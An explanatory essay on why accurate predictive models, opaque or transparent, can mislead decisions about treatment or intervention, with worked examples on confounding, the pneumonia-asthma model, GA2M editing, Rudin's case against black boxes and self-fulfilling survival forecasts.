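# Whether opaque AI predictors can be trusted for decisions that depend on the effects of actions

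## Why a good prediction may not tell you what to do

A predictive model, or predictor, is a rule that a computer derives from past records and applies to new cases. For example, it can use earlier patients' records to estimate a new patient's risk of dying, or earlier pupils' records to estimate a new pupil's chance of leaving school early. Hospitals, courts, schools, banks and welfare offices use such estimates when they decide whom to treat, detain, help or refuse. Many predictors are opaque, or "black boxes", meaning that their users cannot see how they turn inputs into predictions, either because the calculation is too complex to follow or because its owner keeps it secret. A transparent model is simple enough for a person to see what each input contributes, as on a scorecard that adds set numbers of points for age and a fast pulse. A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's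 prediction, produced after the prediction is made.

A predictor trained on past records estimates what usually happens to similar people, given the treatment those people usually got. A doctor or an official deciding whether to act needs to know what will happen if they act and what will happen if they don't. Transparent models have this problem just as much as opaque ones, though much of the argument over opaque predictors is about whether anyone can check how they work. Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, treat prediction, causal inference and decision as mathematically distinct tasks, so success at one does not establish success at another.

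### The basic terms

A potential outcome is what would happen to a person under a given action, whether or not anyone takes that action. The treatment effect is the difference between a person's potential outcomes with and without the action. A "treatment" can be any action, such as a drug, a bail decision, or a reminder sent to a student. Nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same person, so researchers estimate average effects instead. The conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, is the average effect among people who share the same recorded characteristics.

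Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, a long working paper that came out of a workshop of computer scientists, statisticians, lawyers and social scientists, give the standard notation. Y is the outcome, X the recorded characteristics and D the decision, with 1 for acting and 0 for not acting. The potential outcomes are then Y(1) and Y(0), the treatment effect is Y(1) − Y(0), and

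CATE(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x],

where E means "the average of" and the upright bar means "among people with". An ordinary predictor estimates E[Y | X = x], the average outcome among people with characteristics x under the mixture of decisions they happened to receive. A prediction under intervention is an estimate of a person's risk if somebody takes a stated action, for example E[Y(0) | X = x], the risk without treatment.

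Confounding and a lack of overlap commonly make it hard to estimate the CATE from records. Confounding occurs when whatever led to an action also influences the outcome. For example, doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, which makes the drugs look deadly. Overlap means that, among similar people, some received the action and some did not. A bank that rejects every applicant below a certain score has no overlap for those applicants, so it never learns which of them would have repaid.

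Overlap requires that 0 < P(D = 1 | X = x) < 1. The absence of confounding requires that, among people with the same X, the decision be independent of Y(0) and Y(1). If both hold, and one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome, the CATE equals E[Y | D = 1, X = x] − E[Y | D = 0, X = x], which researchers can estimate with enough records. A randomised trial meets both conditions by design because it assigns actions by chance, so researchers can attribute differences in outcome to the action. With ordinary records, researchers have to assume that there is no confounding, and the records cannot confirm it.

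A policy is a rule for who gets which action, such as "admit everyone whose predicted risk exceeds 10%". When help is scarce, a policy can prioritize the people with the worst predicted outcomes (risk-based targeting) or the people whom the help is estimated to benefit most (effect-based targeting).

Developers usually judge a predictor on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well it ranks people who have the outcome above those who do not, usually measured by the AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how well predicted risks match observed rates. If a predictor is calibrated, 20% of the people given a 20% risk have the outcome. Calibration alone is a weak requirement because, as *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) points out, a predictor that gives everyone the overall rate is also calibrated. Both measures compare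 predictions with outcomes that occurred under the decisions made at the time, so neither accounts for the outcomes that other decisions would have produced.

### Two worlds with the same records

A hypothetical hospital has the records of 1,000 pneumonia patients who also had asthma. Doctors sent all of them to intensive care, and 80 (8%) died. Intensive-care beds are scarce, and the hospital wants to know whether such patients could safely go to an ordinary ward. That depends on what share of the 1,000 would have died without intensive care, which the records don't show. The share might be 25% (world A) because intensive care saves many of them, or 5% (world B) because they were never in much danger and the tubes and infections of an intensive-care unit do them some harm.

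| Per 1,000 patients with asthma | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the records, all under intensive care | 80 | 80 |
| Risk according to the best predictor | 8% | 8% |
| Observed death rate at that predicted risk | 8% | 8% |
| Deaths if the hospital withdraws intensive care | 250 | 50 |
| Result of withdrawing it | 170 more deaths | 30 fewer deaths |

The best possible predictor trained on these records gives an asthma patient an 8% risk of death in both worlds and is perfectly calibrated in both. If the same patients without asthma are added to each world's records, the AUC will also match, since it depends only on the predictions and the recorded deaths. But intensive care lowers the death rate by 17 percentage points in world A and raises it by 3 in world B. A hospital that took the 8% as a sign of low need and withdrew the care would cause many deaths in world A and save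 lives in world B.

More records of the same kind would not help. Sosa and Betancourt prove that if two states of the world produce the same distribution of data at every sample size but differ in the quantity of interest, no method of estimation can converge on the right answer in both. In the example, a method that worked in both worlds would, with enough records, almost certainly give an estimate within 9 points of 25% in world A and within 9 points of 5% in world B. But the data have the same distribution in both worlds, so the method's estimates do too. Since no estimate can fall in both ranges, the chances of landing in each cannot add up to more than one, and so they cannot both approach one. This holds however much computing power is available. Sosa and Betancourt say that a new study design, stronger assumptions, outside evidence or a different question could help. Without any of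 these, an analyst can still report a range, but no patient in the example was ever left untreated, so the death rate without care could be anything from 0 to 100%.

The hospital's problem is a complete lack of overlap, which also occurs in practice. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 58 studies that built models to predict how patients fare on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, but 11 gave their main aim as helping to decide whether to start it in a new patient.

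A transparent model would not solve this problem by itself. Suppose that otherwise similar patients without asthma die at a rate of 12%, and that the hospital replaces its opaque predictor with a scorecard that subtracts four percentage points from the risk for asthma. The scorecard would be the same in world A and world B, so its weights can't show which world the hospital is in. Reading the weights can still help, because a doctor may find it odd that asthma lowers the risk and ask how those patients were treated, which is roughly what happened with a real pneumonia model. But the doctor would be suspicious only because they already know about asthma.

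Readable models have misled people in practice. The PREDICT study used the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand to build equations for the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. van Geloven and colleagues entered the details of a woman who smokes, has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and takes medication to lower it, and the equations gave a risk of 11%. When they changed the medication to "no" and left everything else the same, the risk fell to 8%. Anyone who took this as advice would stop the tablets. The likely explanation is that earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model left out, had led doctors to prescribe the drug and had also raised the patients' risk, a problem known as confounding. The comparison was misleading even though the data, unlike those from the invented hospital, included many people who took the medication and many who did not.

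In a British model of covid-19 deaths, fitted to the records of over 17 million adults, current smoking was associated with a lower risk of death. The model also included respiratory diseases, which smoking causes, so their coefficients probably captured part of the harm of smoking. The researchers had warned against interpreting the coefficients causally, but policy-makers at first took the result to mean that smoking protected people, and France nearly left smokers out of its shielding measures as a result.

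Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support*, explains that the general problem with such "what if" exercises is that a user changes one input and holds the rest fixed, although in reality the change would have altered some of the others too. He treats interpretability and causality as separate problems, so his framework has four kinds of model, opaque or transparent, each with or without a causal graph (a diagram of which variables influence which). Transparency doesn't make a model causal, and an opaque model fitted to data from a randomised trial can estimate effects well.

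### What a user can wrongly infer from a correct prediction

In the invented hospital, the information was missing from the records. Even when the records contain the information, it may not reach the user. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinician who learns from a model that a cancer patient has two months to live. If the patients in the model's training data had minimal treatment, heavy treatment might extend this patient's life. If they had the heaviest treatment available, the same forecast is a reason for palliative care.

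They put the point in a small mathematical model. A patient's outcome, where higher is better, is

Y = X + N × A + noise,

with X a characteristic of the patient, A the dose and N the effect of one unit of dose. Past doses varied at random around some average. In one version of the world that average was 1 and the effect N is +1. In the other the average was −1 (which one can read as a dose below some standard amount) and N is −1. The product of the two is 1 either way, so in both versions the best prediction from X alone is f(x) = x + 1, perfectly calibrated, and even the scatter around it is identical. Raising the dose from 0 to 1 improves the outcome by one unit in the first version and worsens it by one in the second.

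If the first version is true, a correct prediction can still mislead a clinician who expects the drug to help but wrongly believes that past doses averaged −1. For a patient with X = 1, the predictor correctly returns 2. The clinician reasons that 2 must equal 1 + N × (−1), concludes that N is −1 and withholds the drug. The patient's expected outcome is then 1, when treatment would have made it 2. Without the predictor, the clinician would have treated the patient. Disclosing that past doses averaged +1 would prevent the mistake, because the same equation would then give N = 1. This works because the original records contained the doses needed to distinguish the two versions, and only the predictor left them out. No such disclosure could help the hospital with the asthma patients.

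Nyberg and colleagues also ran simulations with a predictor trained on 1,000 records. When the decision maker was wrong only about the drug's effect, the predictions corrected the error and outcomes improved. When the decision maker was wrong about past dosing, some runs ended worse than with no predictor. The simulations assumed a perfectly rational decision maker and used a simple linear model with synthetic data, so real clinicians may do better or worse. But the results show that this kind of harm can occur even with a good model and a careful user.

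### When a forecast is enough

Some decisions need only a forecast. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) argues that economists had neglected a large class of them. In its two toy examples, a policymaker considering paying for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dances cause rain, while another who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only the chance of rain.

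They write the payoff as π, the action as X₀ and the outcome (rain) as Y, and split the value of a little more of the action into two parts:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀).

The first part is the direct value of the action. Calculating it takes a forecast of Y, since an umbrella is worth more in a downpour. The second part is how much the action changes Y, multiplied by the value of that change, and calculating it takes causal knowledge. The second part is zero for an umbrella, which doesn't affect the weather, and the first is zero for a rain dance, which keeps nobody dry by itself. Neither part is zero for most medical treatments. The umbrella decision still relies on the causal fact that umbrellas keep people dry, but everybody already knows this, so it doesn't have to be learned from the data. Liu and colleagues likewise distinguish between the causal understanding used to state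 the problem and the causal understanding that must come from the data.

Kleinberg and colleagues use the replacement of worn hips and knees as their example. The operation costs roughly 15,000 dollars, recovery is painful and can take months, and the benefit comes in the years afterwards. For a patient who dies within the year, the operation brings mostly suffering, so a forecast of death bears directly on whether to operate. In a 20% sample of Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, they found 98,090 patients who had a hip or knee replaced in 2010. Of these, 1.4% died in the first month and another 4.2% in the following eleven. They fitted a model with 3,305 variables from insurance claims to two thirds of the patients and tested it on the remaining 32,695. Deaths were heavily concentrated among the patients with the highest predicted risk. For the riskiest 1%, the paper's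 text gives the share who died between one and twelve months after surgery as 56%, but its results table gives 43.5%. For the riskiest 10%, the table gives 24.2%.

They then simulated reassigning operations from the riskiest tenth of patients to eligible patients with lower risk. Across Medicare, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died, nearly four for each futile operation avoided.

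The operation resembles an umbrella only if two conditions hold. First, it must not itself change who survives the year, which is partly why Kleinberg and colleagues left out deaths in the first month. Second, the riskiest patients must not be the ones with the most to gain. To check this, they compared visits for joint pain, physiotherapy and joint injections, and found no significant variation with predicted risk. This evidence is reasonable but indirect. They concede that some of the operations may have followed fractures or other emergencies. Surgery for a broken hip is harder to postpone and may well affect survival, so for those patients the example is closer to the rain dance.

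Newer figures make the case for refusing surgery based on a forecast look much weaker. King, Joachim and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing preoperative planning technology in total joint arthroplasty*, trained an opaque model on 234,252 American hip and knee replacements, with a median patient age of 66. The model had an AUC of 0.761 and was well calibrated. In the riskiest tenth of patients, the average predicted risk of death was 2.66% and the observed rate was 2.50%. But only 0.57% of all patients died within a year, and only 3.57% of the riskiest twentieth did, compared with 35.8% of the riskiest twentieth in the 2010 sample. The populations differ, and the newer study excluded patients whose survival could not be verified, so the two figures do not measure a trend. Still, a surgeon who turned away the riskiest twentieth in the newer study would refuse about 96 patients who would survive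 the year for every 4 who would die.

King and colleagues would use high predicted risk to pick out patients whose anaemia, poor nutrition or kidney trouble doctors might treat before operating, rather than as grounds for blanket refusals. This is sensible medicine, but it depends on the effects of treatment, which neither the model nor the post-hoc explanations that accompany it can establish. The model can correctly predict that patients with low haemoglobin die more often without showing that raising their haemoglobin would keep them alive. The next step King and colleagues propose is a prospective test of whether the tool changes care and outcomes.

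A forecast can also be enough when an action reliably helps everyone who receives it, whatever their circumstances. Liu and colleagues call this a "sufficient action" and suggest, as a possible example, a large cash payment to people in Los Angeles at high risk of losing their homes. If the money nearly always helps, decision-makers only need to predict who will soon need it.

### Three things that might earn trust

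Someone asked to rely on a predictor for a decision might reasonably want to see inside the model, a causal model of the action's effects, or a trial of the decisions the predictor leads to. People often treat these as the same thing, but each provides something the others do not.

Seeing how a model makes its predictions lets users catch errors, add facts missing from the data and contest a result. Sosa and Betancourt think this is required for some uses and unnecessary for others, depending on the question and how serious a mistake would be. As the scorecard showed, users still can't learn an action's effect this way if the records don't contain it.

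A causal model of the action estimates its effect directly. Its builder states which action is under consideration, which variables influence both the action and the outcome, and what would happen under each option. This requires assumptions, and Zapata Gonzalez accepts that in practice nobody can confirm that a causal graph is exactly right, but defends its use because it at least makes the assumptions explicit so that others can dispute them. Causal models also need more data. Van Geloven and colleagues note that predictions under intervention need records of when treatment started and stopped, and of every important confounder, including those that would not improve an ordinary forecast. Trial data avoid the confounding, but trials tend to be small and to admit a narrow range of patients.

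The effect of adopting a predictor depends on how staff use it, so even a correct estimate of an action's effect is not enough to decide whether to adopt the tool. Liu and colleagues therefore treat deploying a predictor as a change of policy. Judges or caseworkers who used to decide by rule of thumb, by category or at their own discretion now decide differently, and the tool's effect is the resulting difference in people's outcomes. On this view, "predict heart disease" means predicting it under one hospital's protocols and mix of patients, and accuracy on a fixed set of past cases is only partial evidence that anyone will be better off. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment can also mislead. New Jersey introduced algorithmic risk assessment for defendants awaiting trial in 2017, and pretrial detention has since fallen by 67%, but Liu and colleagues caution that the effect of such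 tools is difficult to separate from that of the wider reforms around them.

A randomised trial can test whether using a model to make decisions improves outcomes. In the design that van Geloven and colleagues propose as the final test, some hospitals use the model, others carry on as before, and researchers compare how the patients fare. They can do this without knowing how the model works, so an opaque model can pass. But the trial tests the model only with those staff and patients, so the result may not hold at another hospital or explain why the model helped. A trial can also expose failures unrelated to the quality of the estimates. In one large pilot among jobseekers, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended the programme with the best estimated effect for each client, and the caseworkers largely ignored it.

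## Pneumonia triage: the model that learned asthma was protective

The pneumonia model mentioned earlier came from a 1990s project at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University. Treating a pneumonia patient in hospital cost roughly 18 to 28 times as much as treating one at home, and the project's doctors and computer scientists wanted to find patients who could safely stay at home with antibiotics. They planned to use what a doctor knows at the first examination to predict each patient's risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and send the others home.

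In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight kinds of model. Their main dataset held the records of 14,199 adult inpatients with pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. Each record had 46 variables, such as age, temperature, blood tests and a history of asthma. They trained the models on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models included a neural network with about 600 adjustable weights; logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability; and a rule learner, which produced statements such as "if the patient is under 23 and blood oxygen is above a set level, predict survival".

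When a model is used to decide which patients to send home, the important error is labelling a patient safe who then dies. Cooper and colleagues used each of eight models to select roughly the safest 10% of patients, then 20%, and so on up to 60%, and counted the deaths in each group. The models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. When the models labelled about 30% of patients safe, fewer than 1.5% of those patients died.

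*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the neural networks had a higher AUC than logistic regression. The difference was about 0.02 on these data, and on a second dataset the networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. The second pair of figures matches the results in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which used 2,287 patients, some of whom had stayed at home. That gap overstates the network's advantage. Logistic regression's AUC fell from 0.829 with 800 training cases to 0.774 with 1,601, possibly because of how it selected variables. The rule learner scored 0.851, not significantly below the network's 0.863.

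### Why the team gave up its best predictor

Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the rule learner produced an unexpected rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The project's doctors said the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so these patients had probably been admitted directly to the hospital or even to intensive care. People with asthma also watch their breathing and tend to seek help early. Early, aggressive treatment would explain why fewer of them died.

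This explanation is plausible, but it came from the doctors' experience. The 46 variables described patients at admission, not their later treatment. Neither the 1997 comparison nor the 1995 paper on the rule learner reports the asthma rule, so the story depends on later accounts by Caruana, who worked on the project. The explanation also combines two effects that nobody has separated. Any benefit from intensive care would disappear if the patient went home, while a benefit from catching the illness early might remain.

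The rule was dangerous because the project assumed that patients at very low risk in hospital would not be at higher risk at home. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) acknowledges that a model trained only on inpatients cannot guide decisions about home treatment unless this is true, and Cooper and colleagues stated a similar assumption in 1997. The assumption is reasonable for a healthy 20-year-old with a mild infection, but it fails for anyone whose risk is low because of hospital care, as the doctors believed was the case for patients with asthma. None of the 14,199 patients had stayed at home, so the records had no overlap and could not reveal the failure, as in the two-worlds example.

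The team could have repaired the neural network's treatment of asthma. Caruana and colleagues mention retraining it without the asthma patients, removing the asthma variable, or relabelling those patients as deaths. The team rejected the network because they could not tell what else needed repair. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment and survive more often, and the network might then have advised sending them home. The rule learner had exposed the asthma pattern by luck. The team therefore decided to use only models that people could read, such as logistic regression. Logistic regression had also given asthma a negative weight, but anyone could see the weight and change it.

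### How the 2015 model works

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a transparent model that they hoped would match the opaque ones. A generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M, has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where p is the predicted probability of death and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve for one variable, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of variables. Logistic regression is the special case with no pairs and only straight lines for curves.

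Training begins with the curves. The program fits a very small decision tree on one variable, such as age, to the remaining errors, adds the result to the age curve, and moves on to the next variable. It cycles through all the variables many times. Caruana and colleagues repeated this on 100 random resamples of the patients and averaged the results, which reduces overfitting and gives each curve a rough error bar.

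The program then holds the curves fixed and looks for pairs of variables that account for the remaining errors. It ranks all 1,035 possible pairs of the 46 variables, and a check on held-back data determines how many to keep, in this case ten. One was age with cancer. Risk rose with age among patients without cancer but was highest for the youngest among those with cancer, a pattern that adding an age curve to a cancer curve cannot reproduce.

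Finally, the program shifts every curve and surface so that it averages zero across the training patients. A positive value then means more risk than average, and someone editing the model can delete a term without biasing the overall prediction. The finished pneumonia model had 56 terms, and a doctor can work through a prediction by adding them up. A baseline risk of about 10% is −2.2 in log-odds. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If the patient's other terms add up to zero, the total is about −0.85, or a 30% risk of death. Without the fever, the risk would be about 14%.

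Caruana and colleagues compared five methods on the pneumonia patients and on a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The second task used 195,901 patients for training and 100,823 for testing.

| Method | Type | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Transparent | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Curves only (GAM) | Transparent | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
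| Curves and pairs (GA2M) | Transparent | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forests | Opaque | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | Opaque | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The GA2M was the most accurate model on pneumonia and about as accurate as the best opaque model on readmission. Part of its lead over logistic regression came from its handling of continuous measurements. Doctors had divided these into ranges for the logistic regression, and when the GA2M used the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01. The table doesn't include a neural network, but Caruana later described the GA2M as equal to the best networks of the 1990s.

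The asthma pattern appeared again, along with others that the original team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain each lowered the predicted risk of death, and Caruana's 2017 account adds heart disease. Caruana and colleagues suspected that, as with asthma, these patients reach care sooner and receive more of it. The rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease. Caruana believes that the old neural network had learned both patterns. If so, the team was right to worry about what else it had learned.

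The curves also revealed oddities in the data. The heart-rate curve, for example, had a strange shape because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero, meaning "normal or not measured", and none had a recorded rate between 40 and 120.

### What editing the asthma curve achieves

Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. Caruana points out that an insurer who wants to set prices and reserves should keep the asthma pattern, because people with asthma do die less often under the care they get. A doctor deciding whom to admit should not use it. If hospitals stopped providing that care and began sending asthma patients home, the insurer's forecast would be wrong too.

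For use by doctors, Caruana and colleagues suggest either deleting the asthma curve or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Both edits remove a known error, but neither provides an estimate of what would happen to an asthma patient at home. Suppose a patient's risk would be 10% based on everything except asthma, and the asthma curve subtracts 0.3 from the log-odds, giving 7.6%. Deleting the curve returns the prediction to 10%, which is roughly the risk of a similar patient without asthma who is treated in hospital. Redrawing it at +0.3 gives 13%. If the true risk at home were 25%, the correct value would be +1.1, and if it were 5%, the correct value would be about −0.75. The records include nobody treated at home, so the expert has to choose the value without evidence from them.

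The other 55 terms have the same problem, since they too describe patients in hospital. If doctors watch cancer patients with pneumonia especially closely, more of them will survive, and the cancer curve will rise by less than it should for a patient at home. An expert will question a curve that points in an unexpected direction, but nobody would think of editing this one, because it still rises as doctors expect.

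In a later lecture, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana recommends keeping suspect variables such as asthma in the data, letting the model become "as biased as it can be", and editing it afterwards. If asthma were left out, the model could still pick up some of the pattern through related variables such as wheezing, where an editor would find it harder to see.

Even when a model includes every variable, a curve may not isolate the contribution of its own variable. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) show in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* that when inputs are related, quite different sets of curves can predict almost equally well. In one simulation, three variables affected the outcome directly. Replacing one of them with a variable that had only an indirect effect raised the test error slightly, from 0.528 to 0.539, but changed the explanation.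 They recommend showing experts several well-performing models instead of one.

The pneumonia data contain an extreme example. One of the 46 variables counts how many of ten listed diseases a patient has, including asthma. If someone lowered the value for having each of these diseases by 0.1 and raised the curve for the count by 0.1 per disease, every prediction would stay the same, but asthma would look more protective. So the amount an editor removes by deleting the asthma curve depends partly on how training happened to divide the effect between asthma and the count.

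Recent work has made editing easier. *ParamBoost* (Salvadé and Hillel, 2026) lets a modeller require a curve to be smooth or to only rise, and reports a modest loss of predictive performance. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) proposes training a full GA2M first, then pruning or extending it with an expert's help, though this may reduce accuracy. *IDEA* (2026), a method for making language models' decisions editable, lets a user add or remove factors and set how many percentage points a factor should contribute on average. These methods help experts apply a correction but not work out how large it should be.

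### What could have answered the triage question

To learn the risk at home, researchers need outcomes for comparable patients who were treated at home. Cooper and colleagues considered randomly assigning patients to home or hospital, but in 1997 they rejected such a trial as unethical because it would have left some severely ill people at home. They planned instead to use the second dataset, which included outpatients, to estimate a patient's risk if treated at home and if treated in hospital. They would still have had to assume that there was no confounding.

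The neural network in Cooper and colleagues' 2005 paper would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients, whereas doctors had treated 280 at home. Five patients in each group had a dire outcome, meaning death, a severe complication or admission to intensive care for an emergency such as respiratory failure. Cooper and colleagues estimated that following the network across American emergency departments would save about $1.5 billion a year. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, and the estimate assumes that they would have fared the same at home. The published counts imply that three of those 132 had a dire outcome even in hospital.

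The choice of outcome reduced the asthma problem somewhat. Patients who went to intensive care with respiratory failure counted as having a dire outcome even if they survived, so successful treatment no longer made them look safe. But this definition also made the outcome depend partly on doctors' decisions.

A trial can also randomise doctors' access to a tool and leave them to decide where to treat each patient. Cooper and colleagues proposed this in 1997, and the 2005 paper cites a similar controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients. When clinicians had the output of a model that predicted mortality, they used fewer hospital resources and their patients did no worse. This is better evidence for using that model than any inspection of its weights, because it concerns the decisions doctors made with the model. The trial provides little evidence about the neural network, which it did not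 test.

### Rudin's case against black boxes

The team rejected the neural network for a reason similar to a more general argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Its author, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, argues that people should use transparent models for decisions that deeply affect lives, rather than opaque ones explained after the fact. An explanation that matched the opaque model perfectly would make that model unnecessary, and any other explanation is sometimes wrong.

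Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The score takes more than 130 inputs, but not the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, and some may not know it is missing. Typing errors are another problem. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. She compares COMPAS with a list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences, which a computer found by searching for the best short list. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar error rates.

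Rudin considers it a myth that transparent models must be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful variables such as age or blood pressure. In her work on failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Because her team could read the results, they were able to find and fix errors in the data, which improved the predictions far more than switching algorithms did. She concedes that transparent models take more expertise and computing to build, and that companies earn less from a rule anyone can copy.

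She therefore discusses a mandate that would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate transparent model exists. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how well transparent methods performed. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter form, requiring the deployer to prove that no transparent model of similar accuracy exists, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, reach high-stakes use.

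Rudin's argument for interpretable models is strong where the danger is a hidden error that somebody would recognise on sight, but weaker on the effects of actions. She distinguishes explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works, and her mandate compares models on predictive performance. The unedited GA2M would easily meet it with the asthma curve still in place. To catch the error, someone would have to read the curve, find it odd and know how the hospital had treated patients with asthma.

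### How much accuracy transparency costs

Defenders of opaque models usually reply to Rudin that these models sometimes predict better and that small improvements matter when they affect millions of people. Cooper and colleagues made this argument in 2005. They estimated that each percentage-point reduction in pneumonia admissions from emergency departments would save the United States about $89 million a year, and concluded that researchers should seek the most accurate model possible.

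In the pneumonia and readmission results, the choice among transparent models mattered more than the choice between transparent and opaque ones. On readmission, the GA2M beat logistic regression by 0.031 and trailed the best opaque model by 0.0002. A hospital that compared only logistic regression with boosted trees would have wrongly concluded that transparency required a large loss of accuracy. Caruana now says that this trade-off no longer exists for tabular data, which goes further than the evidence. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models made only of one-variable curves fell short of random forests, which is why researchers added terms for pairs of variables. *Survival Meets Classification* (2026) notes that random survival forests, which predict the time until an event, often outperform Cox regression, the standard transparent method for that task.

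An opaque model can also help people build a better transparent one. Yan and Tsaftaris (2026), in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, studied falls and related injuries among 220,341 Scottish patients aged 50 or over, 3.85% of whom had one within a year. They trained a random survival forest and used a post-hoc explanation of it to decide which variables in a Cox model to drop, fit with curves or combine. The revised Cox model had a C-index, a measure of ranking similar to the AUC but for the timing of events, of 0.719, against 0.715 for the original. When they started from all 409 available variables, the revised model scored 0.722 against 0.713, used 129 parameters instead of 423 and was better calibrated. These figures compare only transparent models, so they do not show how much accuracy a hospital would lose by using one instead of the forest.

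How much accuracy is lost also depends on how readable the model has to be. The readmission GA2M had more than 4,000 terms, and Caruana and colleagues illustrated how it worked with the six largest contributions for each of three patients. No doctor is likely to check 4,000 terms for another error like the asthma one. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that even single terms in such models are often too jagged for an expert to compare with medical knowledge. Koike's alternative restricts every pairwise surface to one smooth hill. On six benchmark datasets, it was about as accurate as models with only one-variable curves and came close to full GA2Ms. Making a model easier to read therefore seems to reduce its accuracy a little, though less than the old choice between logistic regression and a neural network suggested.

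All these comparisons use recorded outcomes, which seriously limits their value for judging a triage tool. In the pneumonia data, a model scores better on the test set if it rates asthma patients as low risk, because those patients did survive. Correcting the asthma curve would probably lower the AUC, even if it made the model safer for deciding whom to send home. A hospital that used AUC to choose between an opaque model and an edited transparent one would therefore penalise the edit for removing a dangerous pattern.

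## Survival forecasts that help to make themselves true

If a hospital had used the pneumonia network to send asthma patients home, more of them would probably have died than the network predicted, and the drop in accuracy might have exposed the mistake. But a forecast can also do harm without losing accuracy. When doctors withhold an effective treatment from people with a poor prognosis, more of them die, as the model predicted.

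Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when this happens. They start with a hypothetical medical centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise giving it to fewer patients. The centre decides to treat only those likely to live longest, assuming that the side effects are justifiable for them. To find these patients, it builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. People with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. However, fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiation (van Amsterdam and colleagues cite a 1966 study for this), so the centre now withholds radiotherapy from the patients who would respond best to it.

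Real doctors follow similar rules. The Manchester score, for example, exists partly to keep doctors from overtreating people with small-cell lung cancer whose outlook is poor and for whom they expect treatment to be futile.

### The radiotherapy example in numbers

Suppose the centre sees 1,000 patients, half with slow-growing and half with fast-growing tumours. The numbers below are invented.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
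|---|---|---|
| Six-month survivors, slow-growing (of 500) | 350 (70%) | 350 (70%) |
| Six-month survivors, fast-growing (of 500) | 250 (50%) | 100 (20%) |
| All survivors (of 1,000) | 600 (60%) | 450 (45%) |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Under the new rule, 150 more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises. The AUC is the average score over all pairs of one survivor and one patient who died. A pair scores 1 if the survivor had the better forecast, ½ if the forecasts were equal and 0 otherwise. When everyone gets treatment, there are 600 × 400 = 240,000 pairs. In 87,500 of them the survivor had a slow-growing tumour and the other patient a fast-growing one, and 115,000 are ties, so the AUC is (87,500 + 57,500) / 240,000, or about 0.60. Under the new rule there are 247,500 pairs, with 140,000 correct and 92,500 ties, which gives about 0.75. The model hasn't changed, but tumour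 growth now separates survivors from non-survivors better because the centre has stopped treating patients with fast-growing tumours.

Transparency does not help here, because the model has only one input and anyone can already see from it that fast growth lowers survival. That relationship is true and, unlike the asthma pattern, is what a doctor would expect.

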